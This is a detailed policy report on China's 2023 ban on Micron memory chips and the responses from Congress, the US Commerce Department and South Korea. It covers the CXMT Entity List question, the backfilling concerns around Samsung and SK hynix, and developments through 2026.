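# How the US Congress, the Commerce Department and South Korea responded to China's 2023 ban on Micron

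## What did China ban, and why did the response depend on South Korea?

Micron Technology is the largest American maker of memory chips. On 21 May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told the operators of China's critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. Members of the US Congress called this economic coercion, meaning the use of trade or market access to punish or pressure another country or its companies. They pressed the Biden administration to retaliate. South Korea came into the dispute because two of its companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, were best placed to sell China the chips that Micron no longer could.

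### The review and the ruling

The CAC opened its review on 31 March 2023 with a notice of a few lines. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translated it in full. The regulator said it wanted to protect the supply chain of critical information infrastructure and guard against hidden problems in products. It cited the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Cybersecurity Review Measures, but did not name any product or flaw.

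A review under the Measures normally starts when a critical information infrastructure operator (a Chinese legal category for organizations running networks that the state considers vital) plans to buy a network product that might affect national security. The operator must file with the Cybersecurity Review Office, a unit of the CAC, before the purchase. The office judges the product in that particular use, so the same hardware might pass for a slightly sensitive factory and fail for a core part of the electric grid. In Micron's case, the office instead reviewed everything the company sold in China at once. DigiChina thought it quite possible that the office was improvising, as it had in July 2021, when it opened a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after DiDi listed its shares in New York, on grounds that the Measures did not yet contain. That case led to a fine of about $1.2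 billion.

The ruling on Micron took seven weeks. The CAC found "serious network security risks" in Micron's products and concluded that they endangered the infrastructure supply chain and therefore national security, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*. Zuo Xiaodong, vice president of the China Information Security Research Institute, said no supplier had publicly failed such a review before, and he expected customers in dozens of industries, from energy to finance, to stop buying Micron's products, according to Global Times' *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* (2023). Van Gerven wrote in *Micron ban marks Beijing's first counterpunch* that this was also the first time the Chinese government had specifically denied an American chip company access to part of its market.

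The CAC published no evidence. *Micron gauges the damage after China's sales ban* reported that the CAC did not disclose which products it had examined or how. Micron's chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, said the company did not know what the security concerns were and had received no complaints from customers. The US Commerce Department said the CAC's claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk*.

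The Chinese government also did not say exactly whom the ban bound. When a Reuters reporter asked on 22 May which infrastructure it covered, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to "competent authorities", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on May 22, 2023*. On its face, the ruling left makers of phones, laptops and cars free to keep buying from Micron, but in practice its scope seems to have been less clear. Micron's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to US investors, reports that by mid-June infrastructure operators or government representatives were contacting several of the company's customers, including phone makers, about their future use of Micron chips.

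### Why Micron?

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 24 May that the decision rested on facts and that China's security reviews target no particular country (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on May 24, 2023*, 2023). She turned the charge of economic coercion back on the United States, saying it had put more than 1,200 Chinese companies and individuals on its various lists without hard evidence of wrongdoing. Without a published finding, nobody outside the Chinese government can check whether the decision rested on facts.

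Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whose commentary DigiChina summarised, noted that the Measures count an interruption of supply for political, diplomatic or trade reasons among the relevant risks. He connected the review to the disruption that repeated changes in US export rules had caused in the chip supply chain. On this reading, a Micron chip could be free of technical flaws and still be a security risk, because Washington might one day stop its delivery. That would make the ruling legally coherent, but the same reasoning would apply to every American chip supplier, and the CAC singled out Micron.

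Most observers outside China took the ban as retaliation. In October 2022 the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and Japan and the Netherlands had followed with limits on their own chipmaking equipment. The ruling came a day after the G7 countries agreed to "de-risk" from China, according to *China's Micron ban highlights chipmakers' dilemma as Sino-U.S. tensions grow*, a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, thought Beijing also meant to frighten Washington out of imposing more export controls and to harass the companies that obeyed them, according to the committee's *Gallagher statement on Micron ban*. Scott Snyder of the Council on Foreign Relations was more cautious. He said in *China's ban on Micron tests Washington-Seoul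 alliance* that China was either retaliating or adopting the American way of thinking about technology bought from a rival.

Zack Cooper, a former National Security Council official at the American Enterprise Institute, gave Kim two reasons why China retaliated against Micron in particular. He said the company was "primarily being punished for allegedly pushing to get restrictions placed on" Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of storage chips, which the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist in December 2022. He added that Micron was an "easy target" because the world had too many memory chips at the time.

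Five days after the ruling, CGTN (2023), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, made much the same accusation, that Micron had instigated American sanctions. It cited reports that the company had spent $9.5 million on lobbying between 2018 and 2022 and that about two thirds of the issues it raised related to China. It also said Micron had reported YMTC as a supplier to the sanctioned Chinese company Huawei. This doesn't establish that Micron caused the listing of YMTC. But Beijing's motive depends more on whether officials believed the accusation than on whether it was true, and a state broadcaster repeating it alongside the security claim is fair evidence that they did. Cooper's account seems the most informative available. It is also compatible with retaliation, since the listing of YMTC was one of the US measures that China resented.

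### A market with three sellers

Micron mainly sells DRAM chips, the fast working memory in computers and phones, and NAND chips, which store data for the long term. DRAM brought in nearly three quarters of its revenue in the 2022 financial year, and buyers have fewer alternatives for DRAM than for NAND. *DRAM Industry Q1 Revenues Decline 21.2% QoQ* (2023), by the research firm TrendForce, put worldwide DRAM sales at $9.66 billion for the first quarter of 2023, and The Asia Business Daily reported the market shares. SemiMedia (2023) published TrendForce's figures for server memory, which is probably closer to what an infrastructure operator buys, for the third quarter, after the ban.

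| Company | DRAM revenue, Q1 2023 | Share of all DRAM, Q1 2023 | Share of server DRAM, Q3 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (South Korea) | $4.17 billion | 43.2% | 35.2% |
| Micron (United States) | $2.72 billion | 28.2% | 15.0% |
| SK hynix (South Korea) | $2.31 billion | 23.9% | 49.6% |

Micron ranked second in the first quarter, ahead of SK hynix for the first time in nine years, partly because of its earlier reporting calendar. The ranking matters less here than the small share left to other producers. Excluding Micron's sales, the two Korean firms accounted for about 93% of the first-quarter total. Nanya, a Taiwanese producer, used less advanced manufacturing processes than the big three. Micron's annual report, the *2022 10-K* (2022), had named YMTC and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, as state-backed competitive threats, but in 2023 neither could replace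 Micron in DRAM at any meaningful scale. The NAND market was less concentrated, with sellers including Kioxia of Japan, Western Digital of the United States and YMTC itself.

A Chinese data centre that dropped Micron would turn first to Samsung or SK hynix, analysts told Butts within days of the ruling. The Korean firms might then take the sales Micron had lost, which the trade calls backfilling when a rival does this to a banned supplier.

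The glut made it easy to replace Micron's chips. TrendForce expected Samsung to run its factories at 77% of capacity in the second quarter and SK hynix at 82%, and SK hynix's DRAM revenue had just fallen by almost a third in three months. Both companies had room for new orders and good reason to want them. This is presumably what Cooper meant by an easy target, since in a shortage the ban would have left Chinese buyers with too little memory or higher prices. The spare capacity also explains why Washington cared what the Korean companies did, because if they declined the extra business, the ban would hurt Chinese buyers too. Before the ruling, the White House had reportedly asked Seoul to urge its chipmakers not to fill the gap.

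The argument has a weakness, because memory chips of the same type are nearly interchangeable and sell in a worldwide market. If a Korean firm shifts chips to China without raising its total output, it has fewer to sell elsewhere, and Micron can go after those customers. Micron seems to have been counting on something like this in June, when it told investors that it aimed to keep its worldwide share in both DRAM and NAND over the long term. But Samsung and SK hynix had so much idle capacity in Korea that they could have supplied China without selling less elsewhere.

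### What Micron stood to lose

Press reports usually put Micron's exposure to China at 11% of revenue. The figure comes from the company's accounts for the year to 1 September 2022, when customers headquartered in mainland China accounted for $3.3 billion of its $30.8 billion in revenue. Customers in Hong Kong added $1.7 billion, or 5%. After the ban, Micron also counted indirect sales through distributors and said that companies based in the mainland and Hong Kong accounted for about a quarter of its revenue.

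Micron's estimate of the damage rose quickly. On 22 May, Murphy told a JPMorgan conference that the loss might be between a low and a high single-digit percentage of total revenue. In its Form 8-K of 16 June, the company said that about half of its revenue from China-based customers was at risk. That was a low double-digit percentage of worldwide revenue, above the top of the May range. The written ruling had not changed in between, but Micron reported the calls to its customers.

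These were estimates of revenue at risk, made during a slump. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) shows that quarterly revenue was already down 57% from a year earlier, so it is hard to separate the effect of the ban from that of the glut. The company expected the ban to hurt more in the six months from September than in the summer. By the end of the year, it was also reporting some lost revenue from customers based outside China. Micron did not withdraw from China, and in June 2023 it announced an investment of about $600 million in its Xi'an plant, which assembles, packages and tests chips.

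### Who could act in Washington

The Korean firms had far more at stake in China than Micron, which kept about 1% of its plant and equipment there. Samsung and SK hynix had invested billions of dollars in Chinese factories that make the chips themselves, and those factories needed American machines.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the rules that had angered Beijing. They required American companies to get a licence before supplying equipment to factories in China that make relatively advanced chips. ETNews gave the thresholds as DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, NAND with 128 layers, and logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. The rules also applied to foreign-owned factories, but on 11 October the department told Samsung and SK hynix that they could keep importing equipment for their Chinese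 plants for one year without separate permits.

The waivers were therefore due to run out in October 2023, less than five months after the Micron ruling, and in May nobody outside the government knew whether Commerce would extend them. KED Global reported that both companies had halted new investment in China while they waited. Anyone in Washington looking for a way to influence Korean sales had one here, at least in principle: the department could attach conditions to a permission that the two firms badly needed. (It replaced the waivers with a longer-lasting authorisation that October, and with yearly approvals from 2026.)

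The main instrument against Chinese companies was the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign parties to which American businesses need a licence to send controlled goods and technology. YMTC was on the list by the time of the ban, but CXMT was not. Listing CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, would have hurt it directly but would not have stopped Chinese buyers from ordering more chips from Samsung.

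Gallagher's committee controlled none of these instruments. The House created the Select Committee on 10 January 2023 to investigate America's strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party and recommend policy. It can hold hearings and its rules provide for subpoenas, but it cannot itself legislate, as Mondaq's *US House of Representatives forms Select Committee on US-China economic competition* explained, and it has no part in administering export controls. Congress as a whole could have changed the law, but that is slow and needs both chambers and normally the president's signature. The Commerce Department decided whether to list a company, grant a licence or renew a waiver. Gallagher therefore took his requests to the administration. Export Compliance Daily's *China's Ban on Micron 'Nothing to Do' With National Security* reported that he asked it to put CXMT on the Entity List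 and to make sure that foreign memory makers in China did not use their American licences to fill the gap left by Micron.

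## What did Congress demand, and what did the Commerce Department do?

Gallagher published his demands on 23 May 2023, two days after the ruling. He was then the only member of Congress calling for retaliation, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands action against Chinese chip firm CXMT after Micron* (2023). The Commerce Department strongly condemned the ban that week, but by mid-November 2026 it had still not put CXMT on the Entity List, which was Gallagher's first demand.

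### Gallagher's demands

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a statement in which Gallagher called on the Commerce Department to list CXMT "immediately". CXMT was the Chinese company most likely to gain if Micron lost the market, though analysts told Reuters that its chips were two to three generations behind those of Micron and the Korean firms.

Gallagher also wanted no American technology, "regardless of specifications", to reach CXMT, YMTC or any other Chinese memory company. That meant dropping the October 2022 thresholds for memory chips, which still let factories making older kinds of memory buy American machines. Commerce had in effect loosened the rules a few weeks earlier, when it clarified how exporters should measure a memory chip's features under them. American toolmakers said they could now ship more to China than they had expected, and Lam Research,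 the leading maker of tools for memory factories, told investors that the change could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. Gallagher's demand would have cost American companies sales too.

His third demand was that US export licences granted to foreign memory firms in China (mainly Samsung and SK hynix) not be used to backfill Micron's lost sales. He did not explain how officials would tell a backfilling sale from an ordinary one. The licences covered equipment for plants in China, but much of the spare capacity was in Korea, which may be why he added that South Korea "should likewise act to prevent backfilling". He reminded Seoul that it had suffered this kind of coercion itself, presumably meaning China's retaliation after South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system.

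Other leading members of Congress were less specific. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said on 24 May that the ban had nothing to do with the security of Micron's products. According to the committee's *McCaul Statement on CCP Ban of US Chipmaker Micron* (2023), he urged the administration to make "every act of coercion more costly" and to use the powers Congress had given it, but he did not say which ones. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, called the ban "a troubling use of economic coercion", as Inside U.S. Trade's *Schumer* reported, and said he was talking to businesses and allies. Leaders of both parties called the ban coercion, but in those first days only a Republican had asked for a particular penalty.

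Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the Select Committee's senior Democrat, seems to have made no public statement about the Micron ban, and he did not sign Gallagher and McCaul's June letter. He did support chip controls, and on 28 July 2023 he and Gallagher urged Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, to tighten the October 2022 rules (House Select Committee on China, *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi*, 2023). They wrote to her again in January 2024 about older types of subsidised Chinese chips (House Select Committee on China, *Krishnamoorthi, Gallagher Call for Urgent Action to Reduce U.S. Dependence on PRC*, 2024). None of this shows whether he favoured putting pressure on the Korean companies.

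### The letter of 1 June

McCaul's support mattered because his committee, unlike Gallagher's, had jurisdiction over export controls. The two chairmen wrote to Raimondo on 1 June 2023 that McCaul's committee was the main overseer of BIS in the House, and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 entitled its chairman to information the department obtained under the export rules (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They asked for written answers and a staff briefing by 15 June.

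The lawmakers wrote that CXMT's products "are widely understood to serve military and surveillance end uses" and that the company invested alongside the Chinese government and entities with military ties. As evidence, they cited *Project 506*, a December 2022 report by the consultancy Horizon Advisory. They concluded that BIS had "a strong legal basis" for putting CXMT on the Entity List with a "footnote 4" restriction, which extends the licence requirement to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. They then asked whether the report was sufficient evidence for a listing and, if not, which facts were missing.

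It is odd to assert a strong legal basis and then ask whether the evidence is good enough. The report also predated the ban by five months, so the ban added no information about CXMT's customers. The chairmen treated the ban as a reason to act now, arguing that failing to penalize China would invite more such actions. This may be sound as deterrence, but it doesn't strengthen the legal case. Commerce had grounds to list CXMT if it was supplying the Chinese military, whatever happened to Micron. Otherwise, listing it in response to the ban would have looked rather like what Washington accused Beijing of doing, restricting a company on thin security grounds to make a political point.

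CXMT denied the allegation. A spokesperson said claims that it had a relationship with the Chinese military or took part in national security work "are false", according to *‘The time has come’* (Leonard, 2023). The spokesperson said its shareholders included "reputable" private equity firms, financial institutions and technology companies, but named none. The denial was unsupported and did little to settle the dispute over the consultancy's report.

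The letter went further than Gallagher's statement on backfilling by adding Japan to the countries whose companies should not take Micron's sales. It also asked Raimondo to tell allied governments that American technology in any memory factory, "whether in the PRC or elsewhere", should not be used to support the ban. This request covered plants in Korea, which Gallagher's third demand did not. The chairmen noted that Samsung and SK hynix were receiving special treatment under the CHIPS Act, the American chip subsidy programme, and exemptions from some export controls. They argued that letting the two companies replace Micron at the same time would send Beijing "a dangerous signal". A South Korean vice-minister had already said that Seoul would not intervene in the companies' sales.

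### Could the Anti-Boycott Act stop a Korean sale?

The chairmen also asked whether the Anti-Boycott Act of 2018 let Commerce stop companies, including foreign ones, from supporting the boycott of Micron. The Act continues rules that Congress wrote in the 1970s, mainly to keep American businesses out of the Arab League's boycott of Israel. The chairmen relied on the Act's statement of policy, which opposes boycotts that a foreign country imposes on "any United States person", a term that includes companies. They conceded that nobody appeared to have used the Act against Chinese economic coercion before.

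One problem with the argument is that even the passages the chairmen cited provide for restrictions on US persons. That term covers American companies, the foreign subsidiaries they control and the American offices of foreign firms, but not Samsung or SK hynix when they sell memory from Korea to a customer in China. The Act's prohibitions are also narrower than its statement of policy. They deal with boycotts of countries friendly to the United States, whereas China was boycotting one American company.

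Anti-boycott rules also fit the conduct itself poorly, because they mostly forbid a business to refuse to deal with the target or to promise a customer that it will refuse. A Korean company that fills an extra order is not refusing to deal with anyone, since the Chinese buyer is the one avoiding Micron. A test that covered any sale supporting the boycott in effect could reach the extra order, but it would be hard to apply without also catching memory sales that the same companies had been making to China for years. A server maker that certified to a Chinese customer that its machines contained no Micron parts would come closer to what Congress had in mind.

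The Act as it stood almost certainly could not apply to an ordinary Korean sale. The chairmen seem to have half expected this, since they also asked what amendments would be needed and described the law as a "useful, guiding principle". Export controls were a more promising tool against the Korean firms, because they can apply to American machines even in a foreign company's factory.

### What Commerce said

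The Commerce Department first responded on 21 May, saying that the Chinese claims had no basis in fact. Two days later the White House said Commerce was "engaged directly" with China over Micron, while a Commerce spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters. On 25 May Raimondo met China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, in Washington and raised the ban.

At a news conference on 27 May, after a meeting of Indo-Pacific trade ministers in Detroit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the ban "plain and simple economic coercion" and said "we won't tolerate it, nor do we think it will be successful", according to Reuters' *US Commerce Secretary* (2023). Kim and Martin (2023), in *China's ban on Micron chips is 'economic coercion' and won't be tolerated*, noted that this was her sharpest language so far. She said the United States was working with its partners on the problem but announced no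 measures. She also said she expected companies from Japan, South Korea and Singapore to receive some of the CHIPS Act money. Five days later, McCaul and Gallagher cited the Korean companies' treatment under that Act as a reason not to let those companies profit from the ban.

Raimondo had not set out any steps by 3 June, Leonard reported. A spokesman said the department had received the chairmen's letter and would respond "through appropriate channels". The department does not seem to have made any written answers public, or to have announced any later measure as a response to the Micron ban. One reason may be that several members of President Biden's cabinet were waiting to visit Beijing, and listing CXMT in May would have put those visits at risk. Biden had predicted a "thaw" with China that month. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and officials may also have found the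 evidence against CXMT too weak.

### CXMT stays off the Entity List

In December 2024, the Biden administration's Commerce Department announced a large package of chip controls but again left CXMT off the Entity List. The controls restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors use, and widened the limits on chipmaking equipment. The Japan Times reported that the package stopped short of earlier proposals to sanction more of China's key companies.

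A month later, in January 2025, the Pentagon put CXMT on its Section 1260H list of companies that it regards as Chinese military companies. This was a weaker measure than the one Gallagher had wanted. The designation can lead to limits on government contracts and damage a company's reputation, but it does not stop American toolmakers from selling to the company. CXMT says in its court complaint that the Pentagon published a notice removing it from the list in February 2026, withdrew the notice later the same day, and listed it again in June without properly explaining why. The company sued in the federal district court in Washington on 28 August 2026, arguing that the decision was arbitrary and lacked evidence, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). It told the court that it makes its chips for civilian and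 commercial use and has no affiliation with the military. The Pentagon declined to comment on the case.

The reason for leaving CXMT off the Entity List seems to have changed. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and Treasury departments decides on listings. In 2025 it reportedly decided to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including CXMT and the AI developer DeepSeek. Commerce then held the additions back to avoid worsening trade relations with China, according to *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (Qi, 2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' June 2026 reporting. One source told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, had been trying to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. BIS did not directly address this claim but said it regularly used the Entity List among other tools.

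These claims rest on anonymous officials, but they fit the public record. Shepardson (2026), in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, reported that Commerce added no one to the list between October 2025 and mid-November 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade. If the reports are right, the government's own reviewers had in effect answered the chairmen's first question of June 2023 and found enough evidence to list CXMT, but trade diplomacy stopped the listing.

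### From selling to China to buying from it

By 2026 the glut that had made Micron easy to replace had become a worldwide shortage. The three big memory makers had shifted production towards high-bandwidth memory for AI, and other buyers were short of ordinary DRAM. Apple and other American technology companies wanted to buy from Chinese producers, and Dell and HP had reportedly begun qualifying memory from CXMT and YMTC for their products.

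John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who had succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the Select Committee, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 16 July 2026, urging him not to authorise such purchases. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) makes three recommendations. BIS should tighten the restrictions on YMTC and speed up a formal review of CXMT for the Entity List, citing the Pentagon's designation. The government should forbid Americans to buy memory from either company for AI systems, data centres, federal computers or critical infrastructure. Washington should also work with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep CXMT and YMTC from using the shortage to enter allied supply chains.

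The proposed purchasing ban is much like China's ban on Micron, since it would also keep a foreign rival's memory out of critical infrastructure on security grounds. But the lawmakers cited the companies' ties to the Chinese military, and CXMT can contest the Pentagon's version of that charge in an American court, whereas the CAC published nothing that Micron could have rebutted.

Ro Khanna, by then the committee's senior Democrat, was also worried about Chinese memory but proposed a different remedy. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China's Democrats, he told Lutnick that the administration's approach would "raise prices and accelerate the adoption of Chinese memory chips". He wanted the government to pay the subsidies it had promised to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to Financial News' *U.S. Democrats Say Trump Administration's Review of Samsung and SK hynix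 Subsidies* (2026). Khanna saw the CHIPS Act as a way to keep Chinese chips out, whereas in 2023 the two Republican chairmen had used the Korean firms' benefits under the act as an argument against them.

On 12 November 2026 Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, also wrote to Lutnick. Cotton asked him to bar CXMT from the American market and cut off its access to American technology, and warned against letting the company gain "a stronger foothold in the global market", Shepardson reported. CXMT was still not on the Entity List, three and a half years after Gallagher had asked Commerce to add it immediately.

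None of the three recommendations of July 2026 dealt with Micron's lost sales in China. In 2023 members of Congress had asked South Korea and Japan to stop their chipmakers from selling more to Chinese customers. Now they wanted those governments to help keep Chinese chips out of their own industries. The new request should be easier for Samsung and SK hynix to accept, because it would protect them from a competitor, whereas the old one meant turning away orders during a slump. But companies that buy memory for phones, computers and servers would have to do without a source of supply during a shortage. Samsung also makes phones, so it would be affected both as a chipmaker and as a user of memory.

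## What did Washington ask of its allies, and how did Seoul answer?

On 23 April 2023, a month before the ban, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked the South Korean government to urge Samsung and SK hynix not to raise their sales in China if Beijing barred Micron. Seoul never publicly agreed. Over the next five weeks, its officials said the decision was up to the companies, denied having taken a position, and called the ban a matter between the United States and China.

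### The April request

The newspaper relied on four people familiar with talks between the White House and South Korea's presidential office, according to a repost of the article by Today in the Markets, *US urges South Korea not to fill China shortfalls*. Neither government confirmed the request. The White House declined to discuss specifics, though its National Security Council said that work with Seoul included efforts to "address economic coercion". SK hynix said it had received no such request from the South Korean government. Hwang and Jang (2023) wrote in *S.Korea wary of tougher US anti-China moves for chipmakers* that the report surprised both chipmakers.

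Washington very probably made the request. The White House did not deny it when given the chance, and after the ban the Commerce Department publicly promised to work with allies on "distortions of the memory chip market caused by China's actions", as Inquirer Business' *China's Micron ban revives US trade tensions, fuels Asian chip rally* reported. It is much less clear how hard the White House pressed, whether it offered anything in return, and what Seoul said in private.

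One of the newspaper's sources said President Biden's team wanted to make sure that China could not use Micron to influence American policy. By acting with its allies, the source said, Washington could show Beijing that such moves against American or allied companies would fail.

The timing was awkward for President Yoon Suk Yeol, who left for Washington on 24 April. The trip was the first state visit by a South Korean leader since 2011, according to Reuters' *US urges Korea not to fill chip shortfalls in China*, and it marked 70 years of the alliance. Yoon had taken a harder line on China than his predecessor, and he wanted firmer assurances that the American nuclear umbrella would protect his country from North Korea. But his government feared that US export controls would weaken Samsung and SK hynix over time.

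Korean newspapers described the request as unprecedented. The Asia Business Daily wrote that Washington had often asked allies to help counter China but had never before asked their companies to do so. Hwang and Jang claimed more broadly that the United States had not previously asked an ally for specific action in support of its chip restrictions. That claim doesn't fit their own comparison of the request to a November 2019 American proposal that the Netherlands stop ASML from exporting its lithography machines to China.

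The narrower claim holds up better because the two requests differed in kind. ASML's machines would have helped China make advanced chips it could not otherwise make, whereas Samsung's memory would mostly have given Chinese buyers what Micron had already been selling them. Washington was asking a friendly country's companies to give up ordinary sales so that a ban on their American competitor would fail.

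Korean academics objected on roughly those grounds. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, said in *Samsung, SK in dilemma over US pressure not to boost chip output* (Baek, 2023) that the government seemed to be letting Washington drag it along and should use the country's strength in memory chips to bargain. Kim Dae-jong, a business professor at Sejong University, compared the request to "Super 301", the trade provision that the United States used against Japan's chipmakers in the 1980s. The comparison is loose because South Korea was a bystander rather than the target, as Japan had been, but in both cases an American chipmaker stood to benefit if an Asian rival held back.

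Within a day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the request technological bullying and protectionism and accused the United States of using threats to make its allies help contain China. She appealed to the "governments and companies of relevant countries" to tell right from wrong, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Requests Korea to Refrain from Replacing Chinese Semiconductor Supply*. She also described the Micron review, which was still under way, as normal supervision.

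### What Seoul said after the ban

Jang Young-jin, South Korea's vice-minister of trade, spoke to reporters on 22 May, the day after the ruling. Asked about the American request, he said "it is actually up to our companies", and that Samsung and SK hynix, as global businesses, would make their own judgement. The quotation comes from Awesome Capital's *South Korea Says Its Chipmakers Can Fill Void After China Bans Micron* (2023), a blog post relaying the Financial Times. Chen, a trade journalist drawing on the Korean news agency Yonhap, reported the same message, that the companies should decide and the government had no need to interfere.

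The Financial Times took this as a signal that the chipmakers could fill the gap. McCaul and Gallagher cited its article in their June letter as evidence that Seoul "will not intervene". Jang's words support the chairmen's reading, but they don't show that he wanted the companies to take Micron's customers.

The government immediately denied, on 23 May, that it had given Samsung and SK hynix a green light, and said it had not yet announced a formal position, according to *Korea walks fine line between US, China in chip war* (Park, 2023). It was disputing the headline more than the vice-minister's statement that the companies would decide, which nobody in Seoul seems to have withdrawn.

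By 25 May Gallagher had publicly called on South Korea to prevent backfilling, and reporters asked the presidential office about it. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office on China's Sanctions Against Micron*, a senior official answered that "fundamentally, this is an issue between the U.S. and China". He added that the government would have to consider the various views of Korean politicians, and would watch how the two powers negotiated and respond accordingly. This answer made no commitment and left the companies free to sell in the meantime.

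### Two accounts of a meeting in Detroit

China tried to draw Seoul closer the next day. Its commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met the South Korean trade minister, Ahn Duk-geun, on 26 May at a gathering of Asia-Pacific trade ministers in Detroit. Wang's ministry said the two sides had agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation on semiconductor supply chains. The Korean statement said Ahn had asked China to stabilise supplies of key raw materials and give Korean companies a predictable business environment, but it did not mention chips (Cao, Orr and Lee, 2023, *China, South Korea agree to strengthen talks on chip industry*).

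Chips evidently did come up. A Korean trade ministry official told Park that the Chinese side had mentioned the need for cooperation on chips but that the ministers had reached no agreement. A person with knowledge of the meeting gave Cao and colleagues a slightly different account, that the Koreans had said working-level officials should discuss all industries, not only semiconductors. A Chinese official might have taken that as agreement.

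The Chinese ministry's own account offers some support for the Korean one. The remarks it attributed to Ahn, as relayed in The Asia Business Daily's *China Extends Hand to Korea After US Conflict*, concern trade ties and global supply chains in general and do not mention semiconductors. Beijing probably announced more than Ahn had conceded. It had good reason to, because a public agreement on chips days after the ban would have suggested that Korean supplies were secure and that Washington's appeal had failed.

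Ahn was equally careful with the Americans. On 27 May, also in Detroit, South Korea and the 13 other members of the US-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework announced a supply chain agreement. Park noted that the words "decoupling" and "derisking" were left out of the text, and the Korean government stressed that nothing in it should provoke China. An official pointed out that China was the largest trading partner of ten of the 14 members.

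### Not encouraging, not preventing and forbidding

On 28 May Bloomberg reported that South Korea would "avoid capitalizing" on the ban. According to the version in BusinessMirror, its one source, an unnamed person familiar with the situation, said the government would not encourage its memory companies to take Micron's market share. The source said officials in Seoul saw the ban as an attempt to divide South Korea and the United States and did not want to disturb a long-term partnership in semiconductors.

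This was not necessarily a reversal within a week, though it looks like one beside the headlines of 22 May. A government can decline to encourage sales without preventing them, and Jang had spoken only about preventing them. "Avoid capitalizing" also overstated what the source said, because Samsung and SK hynix would make the sales, and the source made no promise on their behalf.

The White House wanted Seoul to urge the companies to hold back, and Gallagher's demand went further, towards a prohibition. Forbidding the sales would have required some kind of order, and no South Korean official proposed one. It is harder to rule out that officials privately urged the companies to hold back. Scott Snyder of the Council on Foreign Relations told Kim that he believed Washington had discouraged backfilling, but that Seoul had suggested leaving the matter to the private sector "on a case-by-case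 basis". The public record therefore supports the view that Seoul's policy was to leave the companies alone.

That was little better for Micron than open encouragement, because its two competitors had idle factories and falling revenue and did not need government urging to accept orders.

Even a government willing to prevent backfilling would have struggled to recognise it. An industry executive told the Financial Times, as Awesome Capital relayed, that few Chinese companies bought only from Micron, and asked how anyone could examine each deal and decide that an increase had replaced Micron's chips. The practical alternative would have been to cap each company's total sales to China, but that would also have stopped the Korean firms from growing with the market. Jo (2023), in *Is China feeling pressure from its own ban against Micron?*, reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper,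 argued on 29 May that nobody could identify Micron's lost share precisely, so the real American aim was to keep Korean chipmakers from expanding in China. The newspaper was right that the share is hard to measure, but its claim about motive is propaganda, or at least unsupported.

### Pressure from both sides

The United States had more direct leverage over the companies. Samsung made nearly 40% of its NAND at its plant in Xi'an, and SK hynix made 48% of its DRAM at its plant in Wuxi, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix face collateral damage from Micron chip ban* (Hwang, 2023). Both plants relied on the American waivers due to expire in October. Hwang and Jang reported that the two companies had together invested about 70 trillion won ($53 billion) in China.

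China had leverage over South Korea because it bought about 40% of the country's chip exports. Hwang put Samsung's 2022 revenue from China at 31.5 trillion won ($23.9 billion) and SK hynix's at 16.3 trillion won. Jo put them at 54.7 trillion and 12.2 trillion won, presumably because the two newspapers counted different parts of the business. By either count, each company sold far more in China than Micron, which earned $3.3 billion from mainland customers.

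South Koreans also remembered China's retaliation over THAAD, the American missile-defence system that their government agreed to host in 2016. China objected that the system's radar could see into its territory. It then curbed group tours to South Korea and closed dozens of supermarkets belonging to Lotte, the Korean conglomerate that had provided land for the site. Troy Stangarone of the Korea Economic Institute argued that Beijing might penalise South Korea in the same way if Korean companies did not help to replace Micron. He said a broader ban on Micron would put the country "in the worst of both worlds".

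Stangarone's warning was reasonable, but memory chips were a less convenient target than tourism or supermarkets. China could do without Lotte, but if it had barred Samsung as well as Micron, its infrastructure operators would have had only one large DRAM supplier left. Weerasekara and Lin (2023) quoted the analyst Paul Triolo as saying Beijing was "betting on switching to South Korean suppliers". Kim thought China was unlikely to punish companies whose help it needed to build up its own industry. Beijing could still have retaliated against other Korean exports.

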